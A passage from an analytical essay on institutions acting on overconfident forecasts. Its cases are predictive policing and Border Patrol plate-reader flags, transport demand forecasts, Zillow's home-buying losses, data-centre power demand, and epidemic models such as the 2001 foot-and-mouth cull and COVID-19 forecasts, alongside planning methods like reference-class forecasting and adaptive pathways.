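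Police can instead respond to the same sort of forecast with focused deterrence, in which they warn the people at highest risk of violence and offer them social services. The R Street Institute cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Pasco County therefore had a better-supported alternative. But there is no sign that an overconfident forecast led it to choose harassment, since its leaders could have sent help to the same addresses.

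### Flagged drivers and hidden forecasts

Stand-alone prediction products have become less common since 2020, but American federal agencies have expanded their own systems. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) revealed that the US Border Patrol records number plates across the country and uses an algorithm to flag cars by their origin, destination and route. Agents may then ask local police to stop the driver for something minor, such as speeding.

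In 2022, sheriff's deputies in Texas stopped Alek Schott, who had driven from Houston for a business meeting and stayed overnight about 80 miles from the border. They held him for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing. Schott is suing.

Accounts of the system's accuracy differ widely. One former agent told Tau and Burke that it led to contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official elsewhere knew of no successful seizures based on number-plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car said of finding nothing that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". About 15 of every 100 flagged drivers would have nothing illegal in the car if the agent's figure held generally, compared with about 90 if the deputy's did.

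Secrecy makes it hard to find out who is right. Former officials said the Border Patrol had tried to keep mentions of its plate readers out of police reports and court papers, and had proposed dropping charges to avoid revealing them. If police record speeding as the reason for a stop, nobody can later count the stop as a success or failure of the forecast. The Border Patrol's parent agency says strict policies and constitutional protections govern its plate readers, but it won't describe how it uses them.

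In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also use financial data to single out drivers. According to The New Republic, one of them was Kyle Olson, whom police in Montana stopped over a supposedly obscured number plate and who later faced a drink-driving charge. Such a charge could make the stop look like a success even if the unit had suspected something unrelated.

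*'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes ELITE, software that gives immigration officers confidence scores for the addresses of people the government may want to deport. An officer testified that an ELITE lead had prompted a raid, but did not know what evidence the system's recommendations were based on. Laperruque argues that police are starting to rely on software for the suspicion that the law requires them to have before they act.

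Congress and the courts have only begun to respond. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) reported that Senator Edward Markey asked the border agency for details of the plate readers and warned of "a dangerous precedent for unchecked government power". Courts have generally allowed police to photograph number plates on public roads, but Andrew Ferguson, a law professor at George Washington University, told Tau and Burke that judges are starting to recognise that surveillance of everyone everywhere might be unconstitutional.

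### What police gave up

The Los Angeles trial gives some sign that forecasts can narrow where police go. In one division, 62% of the algorithm's boxes were in the same place 30 days later, compared with 3% of the analysts'. But supporters of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols where crime clusters, would expect a good forecast to keep returning to the same places. They have strong evidence for the general approach. In an earlier Philadelphia experiment that Mohler and colleagues cite, areas with intensive foot patrols had 23% less crime than comparable areas without them. The Los Angeles analysts, who moved their boxes around, also put 8% to 19% of them in places where no crime occurred during the tests.

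The boxes covered at most 1.3% of a division, officers visited them only in their spare time, and the department could redraw the map the next day. Place-based patrols therefore do not pass the four-part test. Police relied on the forecasts, but nobody has shown that the forecasts were overconfident or that using them closed off other patrol patterns. Acting early was also reasonable, because a wasted patrol does little harm and waiting for a better forecast allows more burglaries. The R Street Institute doubts that an algorithm adds much to an ordinary map of past crimes.

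It is harder to say whether prediction displaced social programmes. A city can't spend the same money on both a risk list and youth workers, but nobody seems to have documented a city cancelling a social programme because of a forecast.

Ordinary investigation is the best-documented loss, although the case involved no forecast. In *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, Vagle (2026) describes how police arrested Angela Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, after facial recognition software picked out her photograph. Lipps had never been to North Dakota and had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time. A judge dismissed the charges on 24 December, after she had spent more than five months in jail. As with the invented football match in the West Midlands Police report, a simple check would have exposed the mistake. The fraud had already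 happened, so waiting a few days to check would probably have done little harm.

Police forces themselves have found it fairly easy to give up prediction:

| Programme | What it forecast | What became of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LASER, Los Angeles | People | The police ended it in 2019 |
| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | People | The city ended it in 2019 |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Places | The police dropped it in 2020 |
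| PredPol's home city, Santa Cruz | Places | The city banned predictive policing in 2020 |
| Pasco County's programme | People | The sheriff's office ended it under a 2024 settlement |

These reversals are evidence against the idea that relying on forecasts permanently closes an institution's options. But they don't undo the five months Lipps lost or the arrests police made while a programme was running. Those arrests can stay in the records used to train a later system. The company SoundThinking has since taken over Geolitica's customers and now includes prediction in a wider set of police products.

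## Planning: building, buying and closing on a forecast

A railway built in the wrong place is much harder to correct than a police patrol map, which a force can redraw overnight. Roads and power plants last for decades, as do the effects of closing them, so planners have to rely on long-range forecasts. Most of these forecasts come from conventional models. The main exception in this section is Zillow, an American property company that used machine learning to help it buy thousands of homes.

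### Forecast and actual traffic

*How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2013; first published in 2005) compared forecasts for 210 transport projects in 14 countries with the traffic in each project's opening year. The projects were 27 rail lines and 183 roads, bridges and tunnels completed between 1969 and 1998. Where possible, the study used the forecast that officials had when they decided to build.

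The rail lines carried an average of 51% fewer passengers than forecast, excluding two German outliers. Road traffic averaged 9.5% above forecast, but half of the road forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction.

The forecasts did not improve over the 30 years, and Danish road forecasts got worse. When the oil crises of the 1970s reduced traffic, Danish forecasters adjusted their models as if the change would last. Traffic then boomed, and the error grew from 3% to 55% in about a decade. The language models that Merrill and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake of predicting that rapid growth would continue.

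Forecasts can be expensive whether they are too high or too low. Bangkok planned its Skytrain for 2.5 times as many passengers as it got, and ended up with platforms that were too long and trains that sat idle. In Britain, low forecasts led to roads that were too small, and enlarging a busy road costs much more than building it large enough in the first place.

Rail lines also cost an average of 45% more than planned, according to *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013). A line with that overrun and the average ridership, 49% of forecast, would cost about three times as much per passenger as planned (1.45 / 0.49).

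### Slanted forecasts or honest mistakes

Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the rail forecasts erred too consistently in one direction for chance to explain the errors. They think promoters exaggerated demand to win funding. They also collected explanations for the errors in 234 projects. Deliberate slanting was the second most common explanation for rail, but not a main one for roads. These explanations came partly from project managers and partly from researchers, and may not be the real causes.

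One objection to the study is that the opening year may be a poor test, because passengers take time to discover a new line. *Measuring Inaccuracy in Travel Demand Forecasting* (2013) addresses this problem, known as ramp-up. The average rail line would have had to double its traffic after the opening year to match its forecast.

Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau raised a different objection in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (2013). They showed that honest forecasts can look biased if officials approve the projects with the most favorable forecasts. Suppose a region considers 30 rail lines, each of which would carry 10,000 passengers a day. Ten forecasts say 5,000, ten say 10,000 and ten say 15,000. If the region builds only the ten lines with the highest forecasts, each will carry a third fewer passengers than forecast, although the 30 forecasts were right on average.

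If promoters had already chosen the lines and slanted the forecasts to win approval, the forecasts were, at least for the promoters, a way to justify the choice rather than the reason for it.

Neither explanation establishes overconfidence, because the study compared single-figure forecasts with outcomes and did not report ranges. The rail forecasts were too optimistic, while the road forecasts were inaccurate but fairly balanced. A planner who treated the road forecasts as reliable to within 20% would have been overconfident, since half of them were off by more than that.

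### Zillow Offers

In 2018 Zillow began buying homes directly from owners to renovate and resell. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business relied on accurate price forecasts three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021). The company aimed to keep its average result within 2% of breaking even, or $8,000 either way on a $400,000 home.

In early 2021 house prices rose faster than Zillow had forecast, and in the second quarter the company made 5.76% on the homes it sold. It decided to buy homes faster. When the company announced its second-quarter results, Barton said that the home-buying business "continues to accelerate" (Zillow Group, 2021).

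Prices then rose more slowly, and Zillow found that it had paid too much. It bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter but sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). On 2 November, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It reduced the stated value of its homes by $304 million, or about $31,000 for every home it had bought in the third quarter. The segment that included home-buying lost $881 million before tax in 2021, according to Zillow Group (2022).

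The write-down shows that the forecasts were wrong, but not that Zillow was overconfident in them. The evidence of overconfidence comes from the earnings call on the day it announced the closure, when Barton said that prices had differed from the forecasts in both directions "by much more than we modeled as possible" (Zillow Group, 2021). So the company had allowed for too little error, and optimism alone can't explain errors in both directions.

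Zillow may have been misled by its success at a different task, estimating what homes are worth now. Zillow Group's annual report for 2021 gives a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for others. Errors in individual valuations largely cancel out if they are independent. With a typical error of 10% per home, the average error over 9,680 homes would be about 0.1%. But when the whole market slows, most of the forecasts are wrong in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel out however many homes the company buys.

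Barton's account may also be too favorable to the company's managers. Court rulings that Zillow Group (2026) attached to a Supreme Court petition describe shareholders' allegations about "Project Ketchup", an effort to catch up with competitors. The shareholders say that managers raised the algorithm's offers by up to 7%, and that Zillow also cut contractors' pay, which left homes waiting for renovation while the market slowed. The courts decided only that the shareholders could sue as a group, not whether the allegations were true. In October 2026 Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026).

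If the allegations are true, part of the loss came from people overriding the algorithm rather than trusting it too much.

By the time Zillow decided to stop, it had contracts to buy more homes that it expected to resell at a loss. It predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses, mostly on these homes. But the company could still get out, and it sold its homes faster than planned and ended the year with $3.1 billion in cash and investments.

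Barton told investors that the business would need to be much larger to make a steady profit, and that at that size it might one day endanger the whole company. So Zillow learned how unreliable its forecasts were while it could still afford the losses. It then gave up the option of building a larger home-buying business because it was less certain about prices, which shows that better calibration can also lead an institution to close an option.

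### Electricity for data centres

Power companies now have to decide how much to build for data centres, many of which may never open. The forecasts of demand are mostly conventional, although much of the demand comes from AI. In December 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, estimated that data centres used 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023 and would use 6.7% to 12% in 2028.

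The consultancy Grid Strategies found a similar spread in November 2025. Utilities' forecasts implied about 90 gigawatts of extra demand from data centres by 2030, while market analysts' forecasts implied about 65. The difference is roughly the output of 25 large nuclear reactors.

Utilities may overestimate demand because developers ask several of them about the same project. In 2025 the utility AEP Ohio began requiring large new data centres to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they had asked for, even if they used less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. Some of the dropped projects may have moved to other states, but many developers were evidently unwilling to commit to paying for the demand they had forecast.

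Expected demand is also one reason to keep old plants open. In May 2025, days before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to close, the US Department of Energy ordered it to stay open, citing a risk of power shortages. Its owner put the net cost of keeping that option open at $80 million by the end of September, not counting the cost of pollution.

A closed plant can sometimes reopen. In 2024 the power company Constellation announced a $1.6 billion plan to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. It had shut the reactor in 2019 for economic reasons, but Microsoft had now agreed to buy the electricity for 20 years. The restart was possible only because nobody had dismantled the reactor.

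### Solutions that climate models leave out

Energy models have also influenced climate policy. *Avoiding misuses of energy-economic modelling in climate policymaking* (Kaufman and Bataille, 2025) describes three ways such models mislead governments. All the models it discusses are conventional.

Planners sometimes rely on forecasts that extend too far ahead. A United Nations climate report put the cost of limiting warming to 2°C at 1.3% to 2.7% of the world economy in 2050. Kaufman and Bataille call this range effectively meaningless, because the models allow for much less change in energy systems than could plausibly happen. They are more confident in long-range forecasts of warming itself, because scientists understand the effect of emissions on temperature better than they understand future prices and inventions.

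Models can also leave out effects that might change their conclusions. The International Monetary Fund simulated subsidies for green industries and concluded that the subsidies raise welfare only under strict conditions. But its main scenario counted only one type of benefit, the spread of knowledge, and omitted others such as protecting jobs. Other studies predicted millions of new jobs but left out the drawbacks of trade barriers.

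Finally, a model of the whole economy may lack detail about individual industries. Until recently, most such models included only one way to cut most of the emissions from steelmaking: capturing the carbon dioxide from coal-fired furnaces. This was expensive, so the models projected major cuts only far in the future. More detailed studies found other methods, such as using hydrogen instead of coal, and relatively inexpensive savings of 25% to 30% from using materials more efficiently or replacing them.

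A government relying on the older models might never have considered these alternatives. In their three-page commentary, Kaufman and Bataille say the models gave a misleading impression that action on steel could wait, but they do not identify a government that delayed a policy as a result.

### Reference-class forecasting

Planners can correct a forecast using the record of similar projects. This method, reference-class forecasting, has three steps:

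1. Choose a group of past projects similar to the new one.
2. Find out how their results compared with their forecasts.
3. Use those results to adjust the new forecast and give it a range.

Suppose a city expects 100,000 passengers a day on a new rail line. If it uses all 27 rail lines in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' study, including the two German ones, their record gives this distribution:

| Daily passengers | Past lines with a similar result | Share |
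| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 60,000 | 18 | 67% |
| 60,000 to 80,000 | 3 | 11% |
| 80,000 to 120,000 | 4 | 15% |
| Above 120,000 | 2 | 7% |

A line built for 100,000 passengers will probably be too large. The city should plan for fewer unless it has good reason to think its forecasters are better than the others were.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues illustrate the method with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whose team was writing a school curriculum in Israel. The members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team continued anyway and took eight years to finish the curriculum, which schools rarely used.

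The choice of comparison projects can change the answer considerably. The average result is about 60,000 passengers with the two German lines and about 49,000 without them. The National Academies point out that roads need a separate group from public transport. A new technology may have no suitable group. Planners could compare the current data-centre boom with earlier booms, but they might reasonably disagree about which ones resemble it.

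Promoters could also defeat the correction by exaggerating more. Flyvbjerg and colleagues therefore recommend independent review and published forecasts. They say better methods will not help planners who don't want to be accurate.

### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts with possible plans and asks when each would fail, so planners don't have to agree on a single forecast. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out the approach in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). In outline, planners:

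1. list their goals, the available plans and the things they are unsure about;
2. use a model to test each plan in many possible futures, often thousands;
3. identify the conditions in which each plan does badly;
4. improve the plans and choose one that does acceptably in most of the futures.

Suppose a utility can build a large power plant, a small one with room to expand, or nothing. The table gives each plan's gain or loss in millions of dollars. A plan's "largest regret" is the most it could fall short of the best plan for the future that occurs.

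| Plan | Low demand | Medium demand | High demand | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large plant | −600 | 200 | 1,000 | 600 |
| Small plant | −100 | 250 | 700 | 300 |
| No plant | 0 | −200 | −800 | 1,800 |

The small plant has the lowest worst-case regret. If a model gives a 90% chance of high demand and a 10% chance of low demand, the large plant looks better, with an average payoff of 840 against 620 for the small plant. But if the true odds are even, the small plant is better, averaging 300 against 200 for the large one. The utility can therefore protect itself against an overconfident forecast by building the small plant, but it will gain 300 less than it would have with the large plant if demand is high.

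The method takes time and expertise, and it still depends on a model and on which futures the planners include. If they give an extremely unlikely collapse in demand the same weight as the other futures, building nothing may look best. A plan that performs acceptably in every future can also be a poor choice when there is good evidence for one of them.

### Adaptive pathways

With adaptive pathways, planners decide only what they need to decide now, and agree in advance what would make them change the plan. The best-known example is Thames Estuary 2100, a 2012 plan by England's Environment Agency to protect London and the estuary from flooding. Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise, so the agency did not commit to one set of defences for the whole century.

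The agency first worked out how much sea-level rise the existing defences could withstand. It then set out possible sequences of further measures, such as raising the river walls, improving the Thames Barrier or building a new barrier downstream. It monitors ten indicators, including sea level and the condition of the defences, and reviews the plan regularly. After a review in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It plans to decide on the barrier's long-term future by 2040 and to have the chosen solution working by 2070.

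A trigger point has to come early enough to leave time for construction. Suppose a barrier can withstand another 60 centimetres of sea-level rise, and replacing it takes 30 years. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year, the agency has to start once it has risen by 30 centimetres. If it rises by 1.5 centimetres a year, the agency has to start after 15. An agency that was too sure of the slower rate would wait until 30 centimetres, and if the faster rate turned out to be right, the old barrier would become inadequate ten years before the new one was ready.

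The method therefore still needs a forecast, but mainly of what will happen while the next measure is being built. It suits slow, measurable changes such as sea-level rise. Demand from data centres can grow faster than a utility can build a power plant, so if the utility waits for demand to reach a trigger point, it may start construction too late. Keeping later choices open also costs money, because someone has to monitor the indicators and keep land free for future defences.

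Kaufman and Bataille recommend a similar approach for climate policy. Britain's Climate Change Act, for example, sets a long-term target and a limit on emissions for each five-year period. An independent committee recommends changes as evidence arrives. The government still has to set each limit 12 years ahead, because companies need time to plan. Emissions have fallen rapidly since 2008, though that does not show how much the method contributed.

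### Applying the four-part test

Zillow comes closest to passing the test. By Barton's account, the company underestimated how wrong its forecasts could be, relied on them to buy homes, and had to complete purchases it expected to lose money on. It probably also expanded too early, since a few more months of buying at the old pace would have exposed the problem at lower cost. But Zillow did not publish the ranges it had used, and waiting would have had a downside too, because its competitors were already ahead.

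The rail projects closed options, because a city can't recover most of the money it spends on tunnels and track, but it is much less clear that overconfident forecasts were responsible. Flyvbjerg and colleagues' figures can't distinguish cases where officials believed the forecasts from cases where promoters used them to get approval, and the study did not compare building with waiting.

Nobody can yet judge the data-centre forecasts for 2028 and 2030. So far, expectations of high demand have helped to keep some options open, including the reactor at Three Mile Island. But a utility's customers may have to pay for new power plants for decades, even if the data centres never arrive.

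## Epidemics: deciding fast on uncertain models

Delay can also close options in an epidemic. A government that waits even a week to learn more may face several times as many infections when it decides, whereas a utility that is unsure about demand can often put off building a power plant for a year. Governments relied on conventional models for the decisions described here, but researchers have also begun to measure how well calibrated machine-learning forecasts are.

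### How delay closes options

If infections double every d days, they multiply by 2^(t/d) in t days. In one week, they double if the doubling time is seven days and more than triple if it is four (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4).

Suppose a region has 1,000 hospital beds for patients with a new disease, and the number of patients keeps growing at the same rate for two weeks after the region imposes restrictions. If the number doubles every seven days, it will quadruple in those two weeks, so the region has to impose restrictions by the time it has 250 patients. If the number doubles every four days, it will grow about elevenfold, and the region has to impose them by the time it has 88.

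A region that is sure of the slower rate will wait until it has 250 patients. If the faster rate is right, the region will end up with about 2,800 patients for its 1,000 beds. It also has little time to notice the mistake, because patient numbers rise from 88 to 250 in six days.

In the clinic example, the loss from waiting a year was fixed. In a growing epidemic, each day of waiting does more harm than the last, so a government needs less certainty before it acts. It still matters whether the action can be reversed, because a government can lift a ban on large gatherings after a fortnight but can't undo the slaughter of a herd.

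### Forecasts and scenario projections

A forecast describes what will happen, while a scenario projection describes what would happen under stated assumptions, such as schools staying open. According to Chapter 5 of Britain's official technical report on COVID-19, people often mistake scenarios for predictions, and early in the pandemic officials tended to ask modellers to predict the future.

Suppose a model projects 400,000 to 600,000 deaths (a 95% range) if nobody changes their behaviour. The government then closes schools and offices, and 40,000 people die. This outcome doesn't test the projection, because people did change their behaviour, but anyone who took the projection for a forecast will think the model was wildly overconfident.

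The same confusion can make a reader overconfident even when the modellers were not. The 95% applies only if the assumption holds. If the assumption has a 60% chance of holding, and the number of deaths would fall outside the range if it failed, the range has only a 57% chance of containing the actual number (0.6 × 0.95).

Modellers can also use the distinction to excuse a wrong result, since some assumption nearly always fails. A fairer check is to rerun the model with the policies and behaviour that actually occurred and compare its output with what happened.

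### The foot-and-mouth cull of 2001

In 2001 Britain had a large outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. At first the authorities mainly killed livestock on infected farms and on "dangerous contacts", farms that vets had individually linked to an infection. Several research groups modelled the epidemic as it grew. According to *Wrong, but Useful*, a study of uncertainty in disease modelling, the models suggested killing livestock on infected farms within 24 hours and on all neighbouring farms within 48 hours.

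The government adopted this "contiguous cull" on 27 March and partly relaxed it a month later. David King, its chief scientific adviser, defended the models to Parliament, saying "Please do not say it is just a computer model" and arguing that they used data from the outbreak.

Vets confirmed the disease on 2,026 farms, and the authorities killed livestock on another 8,570 as a precaution. These included neighbouring farms, farms classed as dangerous contacts, and farms that lost their sheep in a separate cull within 3 km of infected farms.

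Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor (2006), in *Use and abuse of mathematical models*, criticised a policy "driven by unvalidated predictive models". They put the death toll at about ten million animals and wrote that public disgust had made politicians resolve to consider alternatives, notably vaccination. *Parallels, differences and lessons*, a comparison with COVID-19, gives a figure of 4.2 million animals killed to control the disease, excluding those killed for welfare reasons. Honhold, Donaldson and colleagues (2011), in *Destructive tension*, argued that the spread was already under control seven days before the contiguous cull began.

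The modellers' main defence is a later simulation. Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues (2009), in *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease*, reran the epidemic with an adapted version of one of the 2001 models:

| Cull of neighbouring farms | Farms losing livestock (average) | Length of epidemic (average) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 13,145 | 346 days |
| Some, chosen at random | 10,413 | 208 days |
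| Some, those at lowest risk | 11,405 | 234 days |
| All | 9,223 | 195 days |

The actual epidemic lasted 220 days, and 10,598 farms lost livestock. The authorities had disproportionately chosen small sheep farms for culling, although cattle farms were at higher risk. Tildesley and colleagues estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms. In their simulations, even a badly targeted cull saved more farms than it sacrificed.

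They also argue that culling too little is much riskier than culling too much. When they simulated an outbreak that started in Devon, which has many livestock farms, an average of 1,029 farms were lost without the contiguous cull and 469 with it. In Norfolk, which has few, the cull was unnecessary but raised the loss by only one farm, from 28 to 29.

This defence relies on the kind of model that the critics distrust, and the simulated ranges for no cull and a random cull overlap. The simulation also compares culls only with one another, so it supports the cull over other culls but not over vaccination. Tildesley and colleagues cite earlier work in which targeted vaccination, combined with culling infected farms and dangerous contacts, kept losses lowest. They add that a contiguous cull would tend to increase the number of farms losing animals if the authorities vaccinated.

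A model can also be useful for a whole country but unreliable for a particular farm. *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* reports that the model correctly identified only 5% to 15% of the farms that reported infection. Two runs of the same model agreed about as poorly, so chance could explain the low figure. But a farmer whose healthy herd the authorities killed still had good reason to doubt the model's prediction for that herd.

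The government relied on the models, and the cull was irreversible. It is less clear that the models were overconfident. "Unvalidated" means that nobody had checked their forecasts against independent outcomes, and an unchecked forecast may still be calibrated. Whether the government acted too early depends largely on whether Honhold and colleagues are right about the timing. Even if they are, officials might not have known it in March, because any measure takes at least one incubation period to show an effect.

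### American forecasts of COVID-19 deaths

The evidence of overconfidence is much stronger for COVID-19. In March 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington began forecasting daily deaths in each American state, with ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time. Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020), in *Learning as We Go*, compared the forecasts for the following day with the deaths that states reported:

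| Date | States below the range | States within the range | States above the range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 March | 47% | 27% | 26% |
| 31 March | 16% | 33% | 51% |
| 1 April | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 2 April | 29% | 49% | 22% |

IHME's ranges were too narrow. Its errors went in both directions, so neither optimism nor pessimism explains them. The April updates widened the ranges, and on the dates that Marchant and colleagues could check, 74% to 100% of states then fell within the next-day range. The central predictions did not improve. A major revision in May narrowed the ranges again, and only 45% of states fell within them on 2 May.

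Other models had similar problems. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020) found that actual deaths in New York State fell outside a University of Texas model's 95% ranges 14.6% of the time for forecasts one day ahead and 67.5% of the time for forecasts two weeks ahead.

The White House did use such models. On 31 March 2020 its coronavirus response coordinator, Deborah Birx, said 100,000 to 240,000 Americans could die even with social distancing, and 1 to 2 million without it, according to Axios' *White House projects 100,000 to 240,000 U.S. coronavirus deaths* (2020). President Trump had already given up on reopening the country by Easter after seeing the data and pictures from New York hospitals. WNYC's *Coronavirus Task Force Details 'Sobering' Data Behind Its Extended Guidelines* (2020) reported that modelling and other data had persuaded him to extend the distancing guidelines.

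This case therefore passes the first two parts of the test, at least for IHME's daily ranges, but not the other two. The extended guidelines were due to expire after 30 days, so the government could reconsider, although some closed businesses may never have reopened. Officials also presented a higher and wider range than a model they had cited, which projected 82,000 deaths by August, according to KFF's *White House Using Statistical Models To Predict COVID-19 Impact In U.S*.

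### Combining forecasts

From April 2020 the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, a partnership between the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a university laboratory, collected forecasts from many teams. It also published an ensemble, a single forecast that combined those of all eligible models. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, checked 28 models' forecasts of weekly deaths, including the ensemble, over 79 weeks. These are some of their results for the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead:

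| Model | 95% ranges containing the outcome | 50% ranges containing the outcome | Error relative to baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| Ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| Baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| IHME | 59% | 25% | 0.79 |
| UCLA | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

Every one of the 28 models had 95% ranges that contained the outcome less than 95% of the time, and for half of the models they did so less than 80% of the time. The baseline used the most recent week's deaths as its central forecast, yet its ranges were better calibrated than those of most models. IHME had a lower overall error than the baseline despite being far more overconfident, so an institution that chose a model by its error score could get ranges that were much too narrow.

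The ensemble was the only model that beat the baseline in every location. But it was less reliable when trends changed quickly, which is when governments most need to decide. Cramer and colleagues found that models generally predicted too few deaths when deaths were rising and too many when they were falling. In some waves, including in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% ranges contained the outcome less than 80% of the time. Forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than those one week ahead.

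A government choosing between policies needs to know what each would do, which an ensemble of forecasts doesn't show. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023) asked several teams to model the same set of policies, ranging from reopening all workplaces at once to keeping non-essential ones closed. The teams received the same description of a mid-sized American county early in the pandemic and projected the same outcomes, such as infections and days of closure. The organisers then combined the projections.

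The 17 models gave widely different estimates of how many people would catch the disease but largely similar rankings of the policies. In the combined projection, up to half the population could be infected if workplaces fully reopened, while keeping restrictions in place cut the median number of infections by 82%. No intermediate policy did well on both health and days of closure. A county could therefore see the trade-off between the two without knowing which model was right.

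The method can compare only the options that the organisers list, and the models may agree because they share a mistaken assumption. Agreement also takes time. Neil Ferguson, an Imperial College epidemiologist who advised the British government, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that government advisers' wish for comparable estimates from several groups had sometimes caused delays. On 11 February 2020, Ferguson's group published an estimate of the share of infected people who would die, but the advisers' joint statement did not include one until after 1 March. If infections double every four days, they multiply by about 27 in the 19 days between those dates.

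### Machine-learning forecasts

Recent tests show that machine-learning forecasts of epidemics can be well calibrated, at least on past data. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) used language models to simulate how people would change their contacts, and fed the results into a conventional epidemic model. For forecasts up to four weeks ahead during a second wave, the system's 95% ranges contained the outcome 96.2% of the time, compared with 71.2% to 82.7% for the reference methods. The system was given only the information available in each week, but its language models may already have learned about the pandemic in training, which would make the test easier than real forecasting.

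*EPI-SST* (2026) tested a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, on the abnormal American flu season of 2019–20. The rival models' forecast ranges were consistently too narrow. Averaged over three training runs, the transformer's calibration error was 57% lower than the best rival's, although its central predictions were no more accurate. The test covered a single season, so the result may not hold in the next unusual one.

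A forecaster can also be too cautious and give ranges that are too wide. *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand* (2026) reports that a system's 95% ranges for cases and hospital admissions four weeks ahead contained 97.7% to 99.6% of outcomes, and its 50% ranges contained 61% to 69%. A hospital that prepared for the top of those ranges would probably keep more beds free than it needed.

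None of this guarantees good forecasts in a new epidemic. *EpiWorld* (2026), which develops epidemic models for language-model agents to consult about policy, tested existing models in conditions like and unlike those in their training data. On simulated COVID-19 outbreaks, one model's average error was about ten times as large in the unfamiliar conditions. The language models that Merrill and colleagues tested showed a similar weakness when they kept projecting exponential growth after it had stopped.

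### Report 9 and Britain's late lockdown

On 16 March 2020 Ferguson's group published *Report 9*, which projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain if neither the government nor the public responded to the virus, a scenario rather than a forecast. The report compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic to lower its peak, with suppression, which reduces contacts until each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. It concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time".

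Ferguson's witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) lists several errors in the modelling. For example, the group assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital treatment, when the true figure was closer to 3%. The group also had little time to test other assumptions. A lower fatality rate would have reduced projected deaths proportionally, but Ferguson says that mitigation would have overwhelmed hospitals even at a rate of 0.3%, less than a third of the actual rate. If so, the errors did not affect the choice between the two strategies.

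*Report 9* probably mattered less than its reputation suggests. On 13 March, health service representatives had told the government's scientific advisers that hospitals could not cope under any of the mitigation scenarios. Ferguson says the government had in effect chosen suppression by 15 March, after the group prepared slides comparing the two strategies. The government announced voluntary restrictions on 16 March and a mandatory lockdown on 23 March.

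There is a stronger case that overconfidence closed off an option in the weeks before the lockdown. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* blames poor testing, "misleading assurances" from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared. It concludes that earlier restrictions might have made the mandatory lockdown shorter or unnecessary. In the Inquiry's view, by 23 March the government could no longer rely on milder measures.

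Advisers had also been too sure that they could control the epidemic. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the Inquiry that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures precisely enough to produce a manageable wave, the BBC reported. The chosen strategy, mitigation, made waiting look sensible because it allows a government to delay restrictions until about a month before the peak. Under suppression, a government should act as early as possible. According to Ferguson, the advisers discussed timing only in terms of mitigation until 13 March.

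They also underestimated the growth rate. Vallance told MPs in July 2020 that the advice had changed because the doubling time turned out to be about three days rather than six or seven, though Ferguson later put the figure at 3.7 to 4.2 days. The region with 1,000 beds made the same kind of mistake.

This case nearly passes the four-part test, with early action as the lost option. The government relied on the reassurance and, according to the Inquiry, waited at least a week too long. But the reassurance came without probabilities that anyone could score, and some of it came from officials rather than models.

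Some of the forecasts were alarming, and officials may have given them too little weight. On 27 February Ferguson was more than 95% certain that the virus was already spreading in Britain. On 10 March he asked officials from the Prime Minister's office whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like, because they seemed to think the projections were unlikely to come true. Yet Ferguson did not strongly advise suppression before 13 March, partly because he doubted that the country could sustain it until a vaccine arrived.

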